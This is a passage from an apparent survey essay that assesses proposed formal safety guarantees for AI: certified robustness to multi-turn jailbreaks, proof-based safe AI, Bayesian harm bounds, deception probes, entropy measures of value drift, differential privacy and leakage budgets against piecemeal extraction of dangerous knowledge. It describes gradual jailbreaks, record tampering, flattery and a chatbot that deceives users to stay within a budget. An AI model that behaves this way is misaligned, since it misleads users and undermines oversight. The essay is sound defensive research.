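Some jailbreaks work gradually over several messages. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to certify a minimum probability that a chatbot stays safe throughout such a conversation. Their attacker sees how the conversation is going and can then alter the next user message, but it may differ from a reference message by only a few characters (five in the main experiments).

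If the chatbot stays safe on each turn with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p at 0.95, this lower bound is 60% for 10 turns and 8% for 50.

Liu and colleagues propose two improvements. One groups conversations into clusters and calculates separate probabilities of staying safe within each cluster and when moving between clusters. The other assumes that, with probability at least β on each turn, the conversation stays safe and keeps a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of βᵏ, which they say is better whenever β is greater than p. But under their definitions β cannot be greater than p, because meeting both conditions cannot be more likely than staying safe. They nevertheless estimate β at 0.79 and p at 0.78 for Llama 2.

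Their formula for combining the two improvements has a similar problem. It amounts to multiplying the cluster bound by a power of β, so it cannot give a higher figure than the cluster bound alone. Yet for five turns with Llama 2, they report 36% for the combination and 34% for the clusters. The simpler bound, pᵏ, is therefore safer. Over five turns it is 29% for Llama 2 and 44% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 36% and 55% from the combined formula.

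Even p, which is supposed to cover the worst conversation and the worst permitted message, is an estimate, because the researchers obtained their probabilities from 100 samples per cluster. They also give conditions under which β could be proved from a model's properties, but concede that these often yield a β of 0 in practice.

In the experiments, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations with an attacker who began with harmless requests and slowly escalated. This is well above the bound, but the certificate does not cover this kind of attacker, who writes whole new messages instead of changing a few characters. "Safe" also has a narrow meaning here, because the default detector looks for phrases typical of refusals and for words on a list. A chatbot could therefore give dangerous instructions in unlisted words without violating the certificate.

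### Guaranteed Safe AI

A certificate about a chatbot's words does not say what happens to the people who read them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose certificates that cover outcomes as well. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
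- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In the example of the car, the world model covers the brakes and the road, the specification forbids hitting the wall, and the verifier checks the calculation with b. The world model makes the assumption about ice explicit, which Dalrymple and colleagues claim as an advantage of their approach. They also allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand, a proof of perfect safety over 1,000 steps would only guarantee a probability of about 37% that the system is safe in reality.

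The specification may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Because such harm depends on context, the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but would then have to find out what it believes. A rule against lying raises the same difficulties. An easily measured substitute for harm might work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system starts to optimise against it.

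One compromise they describe is a specification in formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts such as injury. A proof could then show that the system never does anything the networks recognise as injury. People would still have to test whether the networks recognise injury correctly, as with BarrierSteer's barriers.

### The dispute over writing specifications

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI, because even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They want computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the required specification. They write that such a chip could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. In their view, anyone who wants an AI that "never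 lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given the same year, Tegmark (2023) described a division of work in which a person writes the specification, a powerful AI system writes a program and a proof, and a simple checker of about 350 lines of code confirms the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI system or understand the proof. As a small demonstration, his group trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically converted the method it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly.

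Writing such proofs has become much easier. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems that wrote a program together with its proof succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are a year old and probably too low for today's systems.

Lying, unlike addition, has no exact definition. Tegmark and Omohundro say that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and they suggest starting with easier ones, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials. Their comparison with perpetual motion is also limited, because a chip could enforce a specification as strictly as nature conserves energy, but the specification may be incomplete.

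In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues against such certificates on the grounds that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that people can get only estimates about the physical world. For instance, the engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

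Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be another obstacle, since a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the required biology to a thousand years of progress.

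A useful specification need not predict every harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and checking a sequence against a list doesn't require simulating its effects on the human body. A stricter machine could make only sequences on an approved list. This would also stop new pathogens, unless someone approved one by mistake or assembled one from approved pieces, but the machine would be of little use to researchers who need new sequences. In either case, the proof shows only that the machine follows the list, and biologists have to decide what belongs on it.

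Dickson's argument is stronger for deception. He points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and that a chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or send it to a friend. No list of forbidden sentences would solve this. He also asks how a user could know that a proof describes the chatbot at the other end of an internet connection, and concludes that people would need to keep inspecting the actual machines.

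Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson accepts that engineers can estimate failure rates, and Dalrymple and colleagues count a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee. They give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, without anyone having to prove that a bridge would never fall. Such a limit still requires a definition of failure, and it is much harder to recognise that a reader has been deceived than that a bridge has collapsed.

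### A limit on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is correct. It treats harm as a yes-or-no event, H, whose probability each theory can predict, and leaves producing data about harm to later research.

Suppose four theories fit the evidence so far, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. Under these theories, the chance that a certain action causes harm is 1%, 2%, 30% and 90% respectively. The average, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 5.4%. But if the third theory is true, the chance of harm is 30%, so the average is far too low.

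Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α at 5%, the 8% theory is plausible, because 8/98 is about 8.2%, but the 2% theory is not. The estimate of harm is 30%, so a program that blocks actions with an estimate above, say, 10% would block this one.

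With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. The guarantee requires that the true theory be among those under consideration and that α be less than δP, where P is the probability the true theory had before any evidence arrived. As a result, α may have to be tiny. With 1,024 theories that start out equally likely, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Almost any theory that the evidence has not firmly ruled out could then block an action.

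The researchers tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible settings. The machine exploded if a reward was above a certain level, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. With α close to 0, the program blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few arms, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α did about as well as using the weighted average.

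Bengio and colleagues also identify a problem with learning what harm is. Two possible theories are "H is 1 when harm occurs" and "H is 1 when harm is recorded". While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can support the first over the second. If the records become inaccurate, the second will fit the data better, because the data are the records. This is another form of the argument from identical outputs.

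They offer a partial solution. If α is small enough, both theories are likely to remain plausible until the records first go wrong. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the program can block the first attempt to tamper. But records can go wrong without tampering. For example, a successful deception may leave no record of harm because the person deceived doesn't know about it.

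### Finding true examples of deception

A developer who wanted to use BarrierSteer against deception would need a deception probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, like the barriers that Tran and colleagues trained. Tran and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that such classifiers can detect unsafe content well enough for use in leading commercial systems. There is also some evidence that hidden states carry information relevant to honesty. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark said that researchers had found representations inside Llama 2 of which sentences the model takes to be true and which false.

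A probe for falsehood would miss true but misleading statements, such as Mary's reply to John. A probe for deception would have to be trained on correctly labelled examples, which are hard to find. People can usually label bomb-making instructions by reading them, but a label for deception depends on the model's beliefs and aims. Smith and colleagues could not establish these when Gemini, playing a guard, gave the president false assurances.

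Wrong labels can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose researchers label 1,000 responses as deceptive, but 300 of them are role-play. They label another 1,000 as honest, but 50 of those are misleading statements like Mary's. A probe that agreed with every label would score 100%, yet three in ten of its alarms would be false, and it would miss 50 of the 750 real deceptions. Testing it on new responses would not reveal either error if researchers labelled those responses the same way.

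Researchers can get more reliable labels by instructing a model to lie and recording its hidden states while it lies. But those states may differ from the ones that occur when the model deceives someone without being told to. Researchers would need confirmed cases of uninstructed deception to find out whether they do, and to show that a deception barrier satisfies the necessity premise.

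## Attempts to define safety itself as a physical quantity

A physical measure of safety would need no labelled examples of deception, because an instrument can measure energy or heat without anyone knowing what a sentence means. Several recent papers propose laws for AI in the language of physics, drawing on information theory, which from the start set aside the meaning of messages.

### Information without meaning

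In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a theory of how much information a telephone line or other channel can carry. He measured a message by how unpredictable it is. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one of two equally likely messages carries 1 bit and one of eight carries 3. He ignored meaning because a telephone line should carry every message accurately, including a lie. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) explains that his measure depends only on probabilities and correlations, so it does not capture what a message means.

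Measuring the information in a reply, or the energy used to produce it, cannot show whether the reply is honest or deceptive. Suppose two people ask a letting agency's chatbot whether a flat is damp, and both get the reply "No, the flat is dry." The first flat is dry, and the chatbot is reporting what the surveyor found. The second is damp, and the chatbot is following an instruction to hide it. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely, each reply carries 1 bit of information. The replies also take about the same energy to produce, because they are the same length and a language model does roughly the same arithmetic for every token.

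### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to define meaningful information in physical terms. They count the correlations between a system and its environment that the system needs in order to keep existing. The starting point is mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another:

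I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the system is in state x while the environment is in state y. To test whether a correlation matters, we scramble it by making the two states independent while keeping their separate probabilities the same, then calculate how much the system's viability falls. Viability can be the chance of avoiding death, or the ability to keep entropy low, since a dead organism decays towards equilibrium with its surroundings.

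For example, suppose food is equally likely to be at either of two feeders, and a bird always remembers the right one. The bird also remembers whether the garden gate is green or brown, and the two colours are equally likely. Its memory therefore shares 2 bits of information with the garden. If a coin toss replaces its memory of the feeder, the bird goes to the wrong one half the time and is more likely to starve. Scrambling its memory of the gate doesn't affect its survival, so only 1 of the 2 bits is semantic.

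The same test can distinguish some lies from the truth. Suppose half the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, and a forager eats the one she has picked only if a chatbot says it is safe. She always survives if the chatbot is honest. If it always lies, she eats the mushroom only when it is poisonous, so she dies half the time. If it answers at random, she dies a quarter of the time. Compared with random answers, honest ones raise her chance of survival by 25 percentage points and lies lower it by 25. The honest answers and the lies each carry 1 bit about the mushroom, since anyone who knew that a chatbot always lied could reverse its answers. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory allows for this difference by giving information a negative value when a system uses it in a way that lowers its own chance of survival.

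However, most deception does not threaten anyone's survival. John would live just as long whether or not he knew about Mary's date with Valentino. A tenant's damp flat might shorten her life over 20 years but not over a week, so the result depends on the timescale. It also depends on whose survival we measure. *Causal Leverage Density* gives the example of molecules whose information keeps future generations of a virus viable, and the same information could harm the virus's host. Someone measuring harm would have to choose the people and the period, and use a causal model to predict what scrambling would do.

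Even a perfect measure of this kind would not provide a conservation law, because nothing in the definition limits how much harmful information a system can produce. For example, a lie that kills one forager can be copied to a thousand others. Applications so far involve systems much simpler than people. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* applies the test to simulated foragers and notes that no formal theory of semantic information is widely accepted. *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses possible experiments with flow reactors and synthetic cells.

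### Ethical entropy

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, proposes a law under which AI systems drift away from their intended goals unless people keep correcting them. The quantity is "ethical entropy":

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the system pursues goal i. If it pursues one goal all the time, S is 0. If it divides its efforts equally between two goals, S is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The proposed law is that S never falls without corrective work, because random noise in training and loopholes in the reward both spread the system across more goals.

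But entropy can fall while a system moves away from its intended goal. Suppose a model gives correct answers half the time and flatters users the other half, and further training rewards flattery. As the model settles on flattery, S falls from 0.69 to 0 without any corrective work. Fadli acknowledges that zero entropy means perfect alignment only if the single goal is the intended one. A system that always deceives people also scores 0, so the measure loses most of its value for safety.

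The first paper tests the law by simulating its own equation for how entropy changes, with the size of a 7-billion-parameter model as one of the inputs. A second paper, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025), measures the responses of real models. Three annotators sorted 1,500 responses into five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and irrelevant. A small language model trained on their labels reached 94.2% accuracy. Fadli used it to classify 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, half from a truthfulness test and half from a collection of adversarial requests, and calculated the entropy of the category shares.

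The models were Llama 3 70B, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all much older than today's best. They averaged 0.12 nats, compared with 0.70 for less aligned counterparts. Claude and Gemini have no public base models (models before safety training), so Fadli used earlier or less safety-tuned versions instead. The comparison suggests that safety training makes responses more consistent, but it is not evidence that models drift over time.

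To study drift, Fadli simulated 1,000 steps of interaction and assumed that base models produce entropy at a constant rate. The reported rate of about 0.013 nats per step would add up to 13 nats, but entropy over five categories cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

The measure can also rank responses in the wrong order. A model that always complied with a harmful request would score 0, the best possible result, while one that refused half the time and gave a safe, partial answer the other half would score 0.69. Fadli concedes that the five categories may not fully capture strategic deception.

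An annotator who had read the survey could label the first reply about damp as aligned and the second as misaligned. The distinction would then come entirely from the label, and the formula would discard it, because a chatbot that always hides damp and one that never does both have an entropy of 0. Experiments could reasonably test whether models drift towards mixed behaviour. If they do, that would be an empirical regularity, and the laws of thermodynamics would not guarantee that it held for the next model. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) is more cautious on this point and calls its similarly named quantity an engineering principle, "not a Physical Law".

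### Conserving semantic information

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) applies the idea of conservation to hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models present as fact. The paper treats parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and trying to influence the answer. What a part contributes counts as positive and what it takes counts as negative, and information is conserved if the total is zero. In one example, two parts supply 1 and 2 bits and a third absorbs 3 bits into the answer, so the total is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

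Karpowicz proves that, under certain assumptions, this balance is incompatible with three other desirable properties when all the parts hold the same relevant fact and compete over it. These are that the parts report their knowledge truthfully, that every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part, and that the answer is the best the knowledge allows. In a transformer, each part gives every word a score, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of those scores. The imbalance is then the sum of ln Z over the parts, minus ln Z for the combined scores.

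The imbalance depends on how we divide the network. For example, a model that gives two words a score of 0 each assigns both a probability of 50%. If we treat the model as one part, the imbalance is ln 2 − ln 2, or 0. If we treat it as two parts that each give both words a score of 0, the imbalance is 2 ln 2 − ln 2, or about 0.69. With three such parts, it is about 1.39. The model's output is the same in all three cases. Karpowicz therefore says the imbalance reflects the accounting and doesn't show whether an answer has support.

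The paper's second, stricter kind of conservation requires that a chain of reasoning add no relevant information. Suppose a model knows that a train leaves at 9:15 and that the walk to the station takes 20 minutes. Working out that the traveller must leave by 8:55 makes a useful new fact available, so the rule forbids it. The proof is that the information in each step is never negative and cannot exceed the total, so if the total is zero, every step contributes nothing. Karpowicz concludes that strict conservation "forbids even harmless novelty". It also permits some harmful answers, since a model could repeat a poison recipe from its starting material without adding anything.

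Karpowicz recommends containment instead. People choose a body of evidence, and the model's answers may contain only claims that follow from it. This rule is an invariant that a program can check if each answer contains finitely many claims and an algorithm can decide what the evidence implies. Someone must also translate ordinary sentences into separate claims. Karpowicz leaves experimental tests of the formal results to later work.

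Containment does distinguish the two replies about damp, provided the surveyor's findings are in the evidence. "The flat is dry" follows from the first survey but not from the second. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the surveys. Karpowicz gives the example of a document that wrongly says water boils at 100°C at every altitude. An answer repeating this for the summit of Everest would pass, although the true figure is near 70°C. A correct answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia would fail if the evidence covered only the country's population and largest cities. Mary's reply to John would pass if the evidence included Valentino's illness, because containment does not forbid true statements that mislead.

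### Limits on physical effects

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* stays closest to physics. It defines intelligence as the useful work a system causes in its environment, divided by the information it processes irreversibly:

χ = W / I

Processing is irreversible if it erases distinctions, as when a computer resets a counter and loses the old value. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and a generalisation of it implies that every such loss uses some physical resource. The theory's safety proposals include keeping χ within an acceptable range and capping both the rate of work and the rate of irreversible processing. Capping efficiency alone would not be enough, because an inefficient system could still have enormous effects by using more resources.

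One of the paper's simulations shows that χ can have little to do with behaviour. A digital circuit and a set of oscillators both identified the frequency of a signal with perfect accuracy, but the oscillators scored about 1,000 times higher for intelligence because they erased far less information in reaching the same answers. The two replies about damp, by contrast, require the same amount of processing, but only one is honest.

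The two replies may have different effects later. A tenant in the damp flat might run a heater all winter, which would count towards W because the theory includes all downstream effects. But an honest reply that persuaded someone to move across the country could lead to more physical work than the lie. The theory could be restricted to work that serves a chosen goal, but then people have to specify the goal. In the simulation, for instance, useful work meant classification accuracy, which depends on knowing the correct answers.

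Counting downstream effects also makes W difficult to cap. A match releases about 1,000 joules, while a forest fire that burns 1,000 tonnes of wood releases about 15 trillion. The theory compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so it attributes the fire to whoever struck the match. A meter can measure the energy an AI system delivers directly, but it cannot measure in advance what the system will set off. The paper presents its limits as conditions under which intelligent systems can remain stable, not as rules for software to enforce. It also recognises that a highly capable system that preserves itself indefinitely poses the harder safety problem.

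A cap on direct physical work still meaningfully limits scale, for the same reason that the winch in the sealed box could not lift its weight by 10 metres. A robot that can deliver at most 100 watts, and has no other store of energy to draw on, can do no more than 360,000 joules of work in an hour. Lifting a 10-tonne block by 5 metres takes about 490,000 joules, so the robot could not do it in that time.

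Limits on processing can restrict the scale of fraud in a similar way. If a capped system can write five messages a second, it can write at most 432,000 a day, too few to send an individual message to each of 10 million people. This limit depends on the system's efficiency, since a machine that needed a thousandth of the irreversible processing per message could write 1,000 times as many under the same cap. The cap also restricts fraud only if each message must be written separately, since an ordinary mailing program could send one false message to all 10 million people.

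## Limiting information: from privacy budgets to dangerous knowledge

A false message can do great damage even if sending it takes little energy. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit what people can learn from a system rather than limit its physical effects. Such limits have been used longest in databases. Since 2006, computer scientists have had a way to limit how much a database reveals about each person in it, using a number that adds up from one answer to the next. They developed it after proving that a more ambitious goal was impossible.

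### The goal that proved impossible

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard for privacy under which access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. A hospital that met this standard could publish statistics about its patients without revealing anything new about any particular patient.

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet the standard. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives a fuller proof. In its example, a person's exact height is a secret. Suppose a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and somebody already knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals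 little. But if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, this person learns that Gross is 64 inches tall, even if the database has no record of her.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with answers that people can get from the database but could not have predicted, and turns them into a string r of random-looking bits. Let y be a secret of the same length. The attacker receives a hint from outside the database, y ⊕ r, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. If y is 1011 and r is 0110, the hint is 1101. The hint is useless by itself, because any four-bit secret could have produced it. But anyone with access to the database can work out r and recover the secret by computing 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011.

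Making the answers slightly inaccurate doesn't prevent this. Dwork and Naor use error-correcting codes to recover the same r from any answers close enough to the truth to be useful. A database that returned nothing, or only random noise, would reveal no secrets, but it would be useless. Dwork and Naor concede that the attacker in their proof is arguably contrived. They conclude that any promise about disclosure has to take account of what people already know.

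Encryption does meet a similar standard, since someone who intercepts a well-encrypted message learns nothing about its contents. Dwork explains that the intended reader of an encrypted message has a key and the eavesdropper does not, whereas a database's user and its attacker may be the same person. An AI company has this problem too when a student and a would-be poisoner ask the same question.

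### Differential privacy

Dwork and Frank McSherry replaced Dalenius's goal with a comparison between two databases, one with a certain person's record and one without it. Let K be a procedure for answering questions that makes some random choices. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

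One person's participation can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. When ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.105, so a result that had a 10% chance without that person's record has at most about an 11% chance with it.

K does this by adding random noise to its answers. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, show why exact answers are risky even when every question concerns a large group. Suppose someone asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. If the answers are 812 and 811, Mr X has the trait. A standard way to report a count with ε at 0.1 adds a random error averaging about 10 in size. The database might then return 805 and 822, which would reveal very little about Mr X.

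A supervisor could instead try to detect such pairs of questions. But a refusal to answer can itself reveal information, and no algorithm can identify every dangerous pair if users can ask sufficiently complicated questions.

The values of ε add up, provided each answer has fresh noise. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1, because the factors multiply, and ten factors of e^0.1 give e, or about 2.72. The database's owner can therefore set a total budget in advance and stop answering once the answers reach it. Some such limit is unavoidable. Dwork and Roth state as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, whatever method the owner uses.

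This conservation argument satisfies all three premises. The owner controls the supply. The monotonicity premise holds because nobody can increase ε by copying, analysing or combining the answers. The necessity premise follows from the definition. Suppose an insurer would have a 2% chance of rejecting a woman if her record were not in the database. With a budget of 1, including her record can raise that chance to at most 2% × 2.72, or about 5.4%. Raising it to 50% would require a factor of 25, and therefore a budget of at least ln 25, or about 3.2.

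This guarantee doesn't require a definition of harm. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains that differential privacy covers all kinds of harm and benefit at once, because it limits how much the probability of any output can change. The guarantee also holds whatever the insurer already knows. Like noninterference, differential privacy compares two runs of a system, but it allows them to differ slightly.

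NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, although a lack of standards can make vendors' guarantees hard to assess. The mathematics does not determine how large the privacy budget should be. Dwork calls that a social question, complicated by how a person's privacy losses accumulate across many databases over a lifetime.

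### Harm that the budget permits

Dwork also gives an example to show that differential privacy doesn't cover the consequences of what a study discovers, only those of taking part in it. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen even if she had stayed out of the study, so differential privacy doesn't count this as a loss of privacy. The finding may also help her, if it persuades her to give up smoking.

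Dangerous knowledge usually appears in many documents. Suppose 1,000 of a language model's training documents describe a certain laboratory technique. Leaving out any one of them would barely change what the model learns, so the model could explain the technique in full and still satisfy a very strict privacy budget for each document.

The definition also covers groups of records, with a factor of e^(cε) for c records. If ε is 0.1 and c is 1,000, the factor is e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. Dwork and Naor intended the protection to weaken for large groups, since statistical databases are meant to reveal facts about them.

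A developer who wants to ration dangerous knowledge therefore has to choose the topic and measure what people learn about it. This requires defining the harm, which differential privacy does not require.

### Capacity and leakage

Information crossing a boundary can be measured in two ways. Channel capacity is the most bits that can cross in a given time, regardless of their meaning. Leakage is how much an observer learns about a particular secret or topic from the bits that cross.

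A secret split into two parts shows how far these can diverge. Let S be a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Toss a coin to get a second bit, A, and let B = A ⊕ S. There are four equally likely cases:

| S | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An observer who sees only that B is 1 knows that the second or third case is true. S is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the observer has learned nothing about S. The same goes for someone who sees only A. But someone who sees both can calculate A ⊕ B, which is S, so the two messages together leak 1 bit even though each leaks 0 bits on its own.

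So leakage is not additive, and summing the leakage from each message can also overestimate the total. If someone sends S twice, each message leaks 1 bit, but the two together leak only 1.

Capacity is easier to work with. Sending A and B takes two bits, and the leakage from a set of messages can never exceed the number of bits sent, whatever the observer already knows. Someone who already has A learns 1 bit about S from B, which is as much as B can carry. A guard who counts bits can therefore ignore outside knowledge, which a guard who measures leakage must take into account. In the height example, the fact about Gross corresponds to A and the published average to B.

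Privacy budgets add up despite this because each answer must stay within its limit even for someone who has seen all the earlier answers. A database that published A and then A ⊕ S would break this rule with its second answer, which reveals S with certainty because A is already public.

### A budget for dangerous knowledge

Early attempts to protect medical records removed patients' names and published the rest. As Dwork and Roth recount, researchers identified the records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching them with the public voter list. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies are making a similar mistake when they check a model's replies one at a time, because replies that are each acceptable may together reveal something dangerous. Instead, the paper proposes limiting how much dangerous information leaks.

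Their measure applies to a question whose correct answer the company does not want people to learn. If a person's confidence in the correct answer goes from p₀ to p₁, the leakage in bits is

p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀)

A rise from 10% to 90% gives 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it gives only 0.03 bits because the formula multiplies the logarithm by p₁, the final probability. This small result reflects that the person remains almost as ignorant as before. Like uplift, leakage depends on what the person already knew. Someone who goes from 90% to 95% gains about 0.07 bits, even if the same reply would have taught a beginner much more.

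Glukhov and colleagues then define an information censorship mechanism, a program that alters a model's replies so that the expected leakage from one interaction is at most ε. The limit has to hold for the most revealing prompt and for every starting belief on a specified list. They prove that over k separate interactions,

total leakage ≤ kε + dependency term

The dependency term measures how much information each reply shares with the earlier ones, given the answer to the forbidden question. If the replies are independent given that answer, the term is 0 and the budget adds up as in differential privacy. For example, 100 interactions at 0.01 bits each leak at most 1 bit in total.

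In the split secret, however, ε is 0 and the dependency term accounts for the whole leak. Given S, A determines B, so the two messages share 1 bit. To rely on the bound, a company would therefore have to know how all of a model's possible replies depend on one another, and nobody can calculate this for a large language model. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the term could be 0 if a single true answer determines every reply, but that condition fails here because S does not determine the coin toss.

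The limit also makes the system less useful. The simplest mechanism in the paper returns the model's reply with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. To keep leakage below ε, t must be ε divided by the most that any single reply could leak. Suppose the company allows 1 bit over 100 interactions, so ε is 0.01, and the most revealing reply would leak 2 bits. Then t is 0.5%, so users get one real reply in 200 and average usefulness falls in the same proportion. A company could apply the mechanism only to sensitive topics, but it would first have to decide which topics are sensitive.

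A second theorem covers every mechanism that respects the limit. Suppose a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question and start with the same beliefs. The researcher can learn at most ε, plus whatever the reply reveals about answers the company permits. If the useful answer is the forbidden one, the researcher learns hardly anything.

As with Dalenius's goal, the difficulty is that nothing distinguishes the two users. Some companies try to tell them apart by vetting users. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), organisations can apply for exemptions from some of the filters on its models if Anthropic has verified that they are legitimate, take basic security measures and have a record of following its rules. The two users can then receive different replies, so the theorem no longer implies that the researcher must be denied the information,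 but the guarantee now depends on the vetting.

Leakage also falls towards 0 if a chatbot convinces someone of a wrong answer, because p₁ falls towards 0. Glukhov and colleagues consider this acceptable, because the person has become confident of something permissible. But a chatbot could therefore stay within its budget for dangerous knowledge by deceiving its users, including the vaccine researcher.

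### What a defender has to remember

A company that wants to track what users have learned needs a record of the conversation. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a record of only recent messages is not enough.

The proof uses a prompt that is harmless by itself and appears in two conversations. In the first, answering it helps the user and refusing does not help at all. In the second, answering it completes something harmful. A defender that sees only the latest prompt must answer it with the same probability p in both conversations. It fails in the second with probability p, so guaranteeing that it never fails requires p to be 0. The defender then never helps the user in the first conversation.

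Letting the defender see the last ten prompts, or the last thousand, does not solve the problem, because the message that distinguishes the conversations may have come earlier. The argument from identical outputs applies again, with recent prompts as the record. With the split secret, answering a request for B is harmless if the user has never seen A, but it reveals S to a user who received A a thousand messages ago.

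La Malfa and colleagues' remedy is a "watchman", a running summary of the conversation that keeps whatever matters for safety. A defender with a suitable watchman can avoid every failure and still be of some help. Their theorem requires, among other things, that constant refusal never causes harm, and that an answer a harmless user needs could never complete a harm for a malicious user with the same history. The second condition is demanding because if a vaccine researcher and an attacker send exactly the same messages, even a defender that remembers the whole conversation perfectly cannot tell them apart.

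The summary need not be large. With m relevant pieces of information, an exact watchman may need 2ᵐ states, one for each combination of pieces that the user might already have. For 40 pieces, that is about 1.1 trillion states, but 40 bits of memory are enough to record which one applies.

Deciding whether a combination is harmful can be much harder. Suppose the defender can only test one exact set of pieces at a time, together with the new prompt. With 40 earlier pieces, the defender might need to test all 1.1 trillion subsets. But if adding pieces never makes a harmful set harmless, a single test of everything the user has is enough. Spera's model of AI agents also has this property, so one closure check can cover a whole team.

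Most real watchmen would make mistakes. If a watchman wrongly treats an unsafe situation as safe with probability at most 0.1%, a 20-turn conversation fails with probability at most 2%. The 0.1% has to be a worst-case figure because an attacker can look for situations the watchman tends to miss.

The mathematics treats several cooperating attackers as one, which assumes that the defender can link their messages. In practice, if someone obtained A from one company and B from another, neither company would have a record of both.

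### Copying a model's weights

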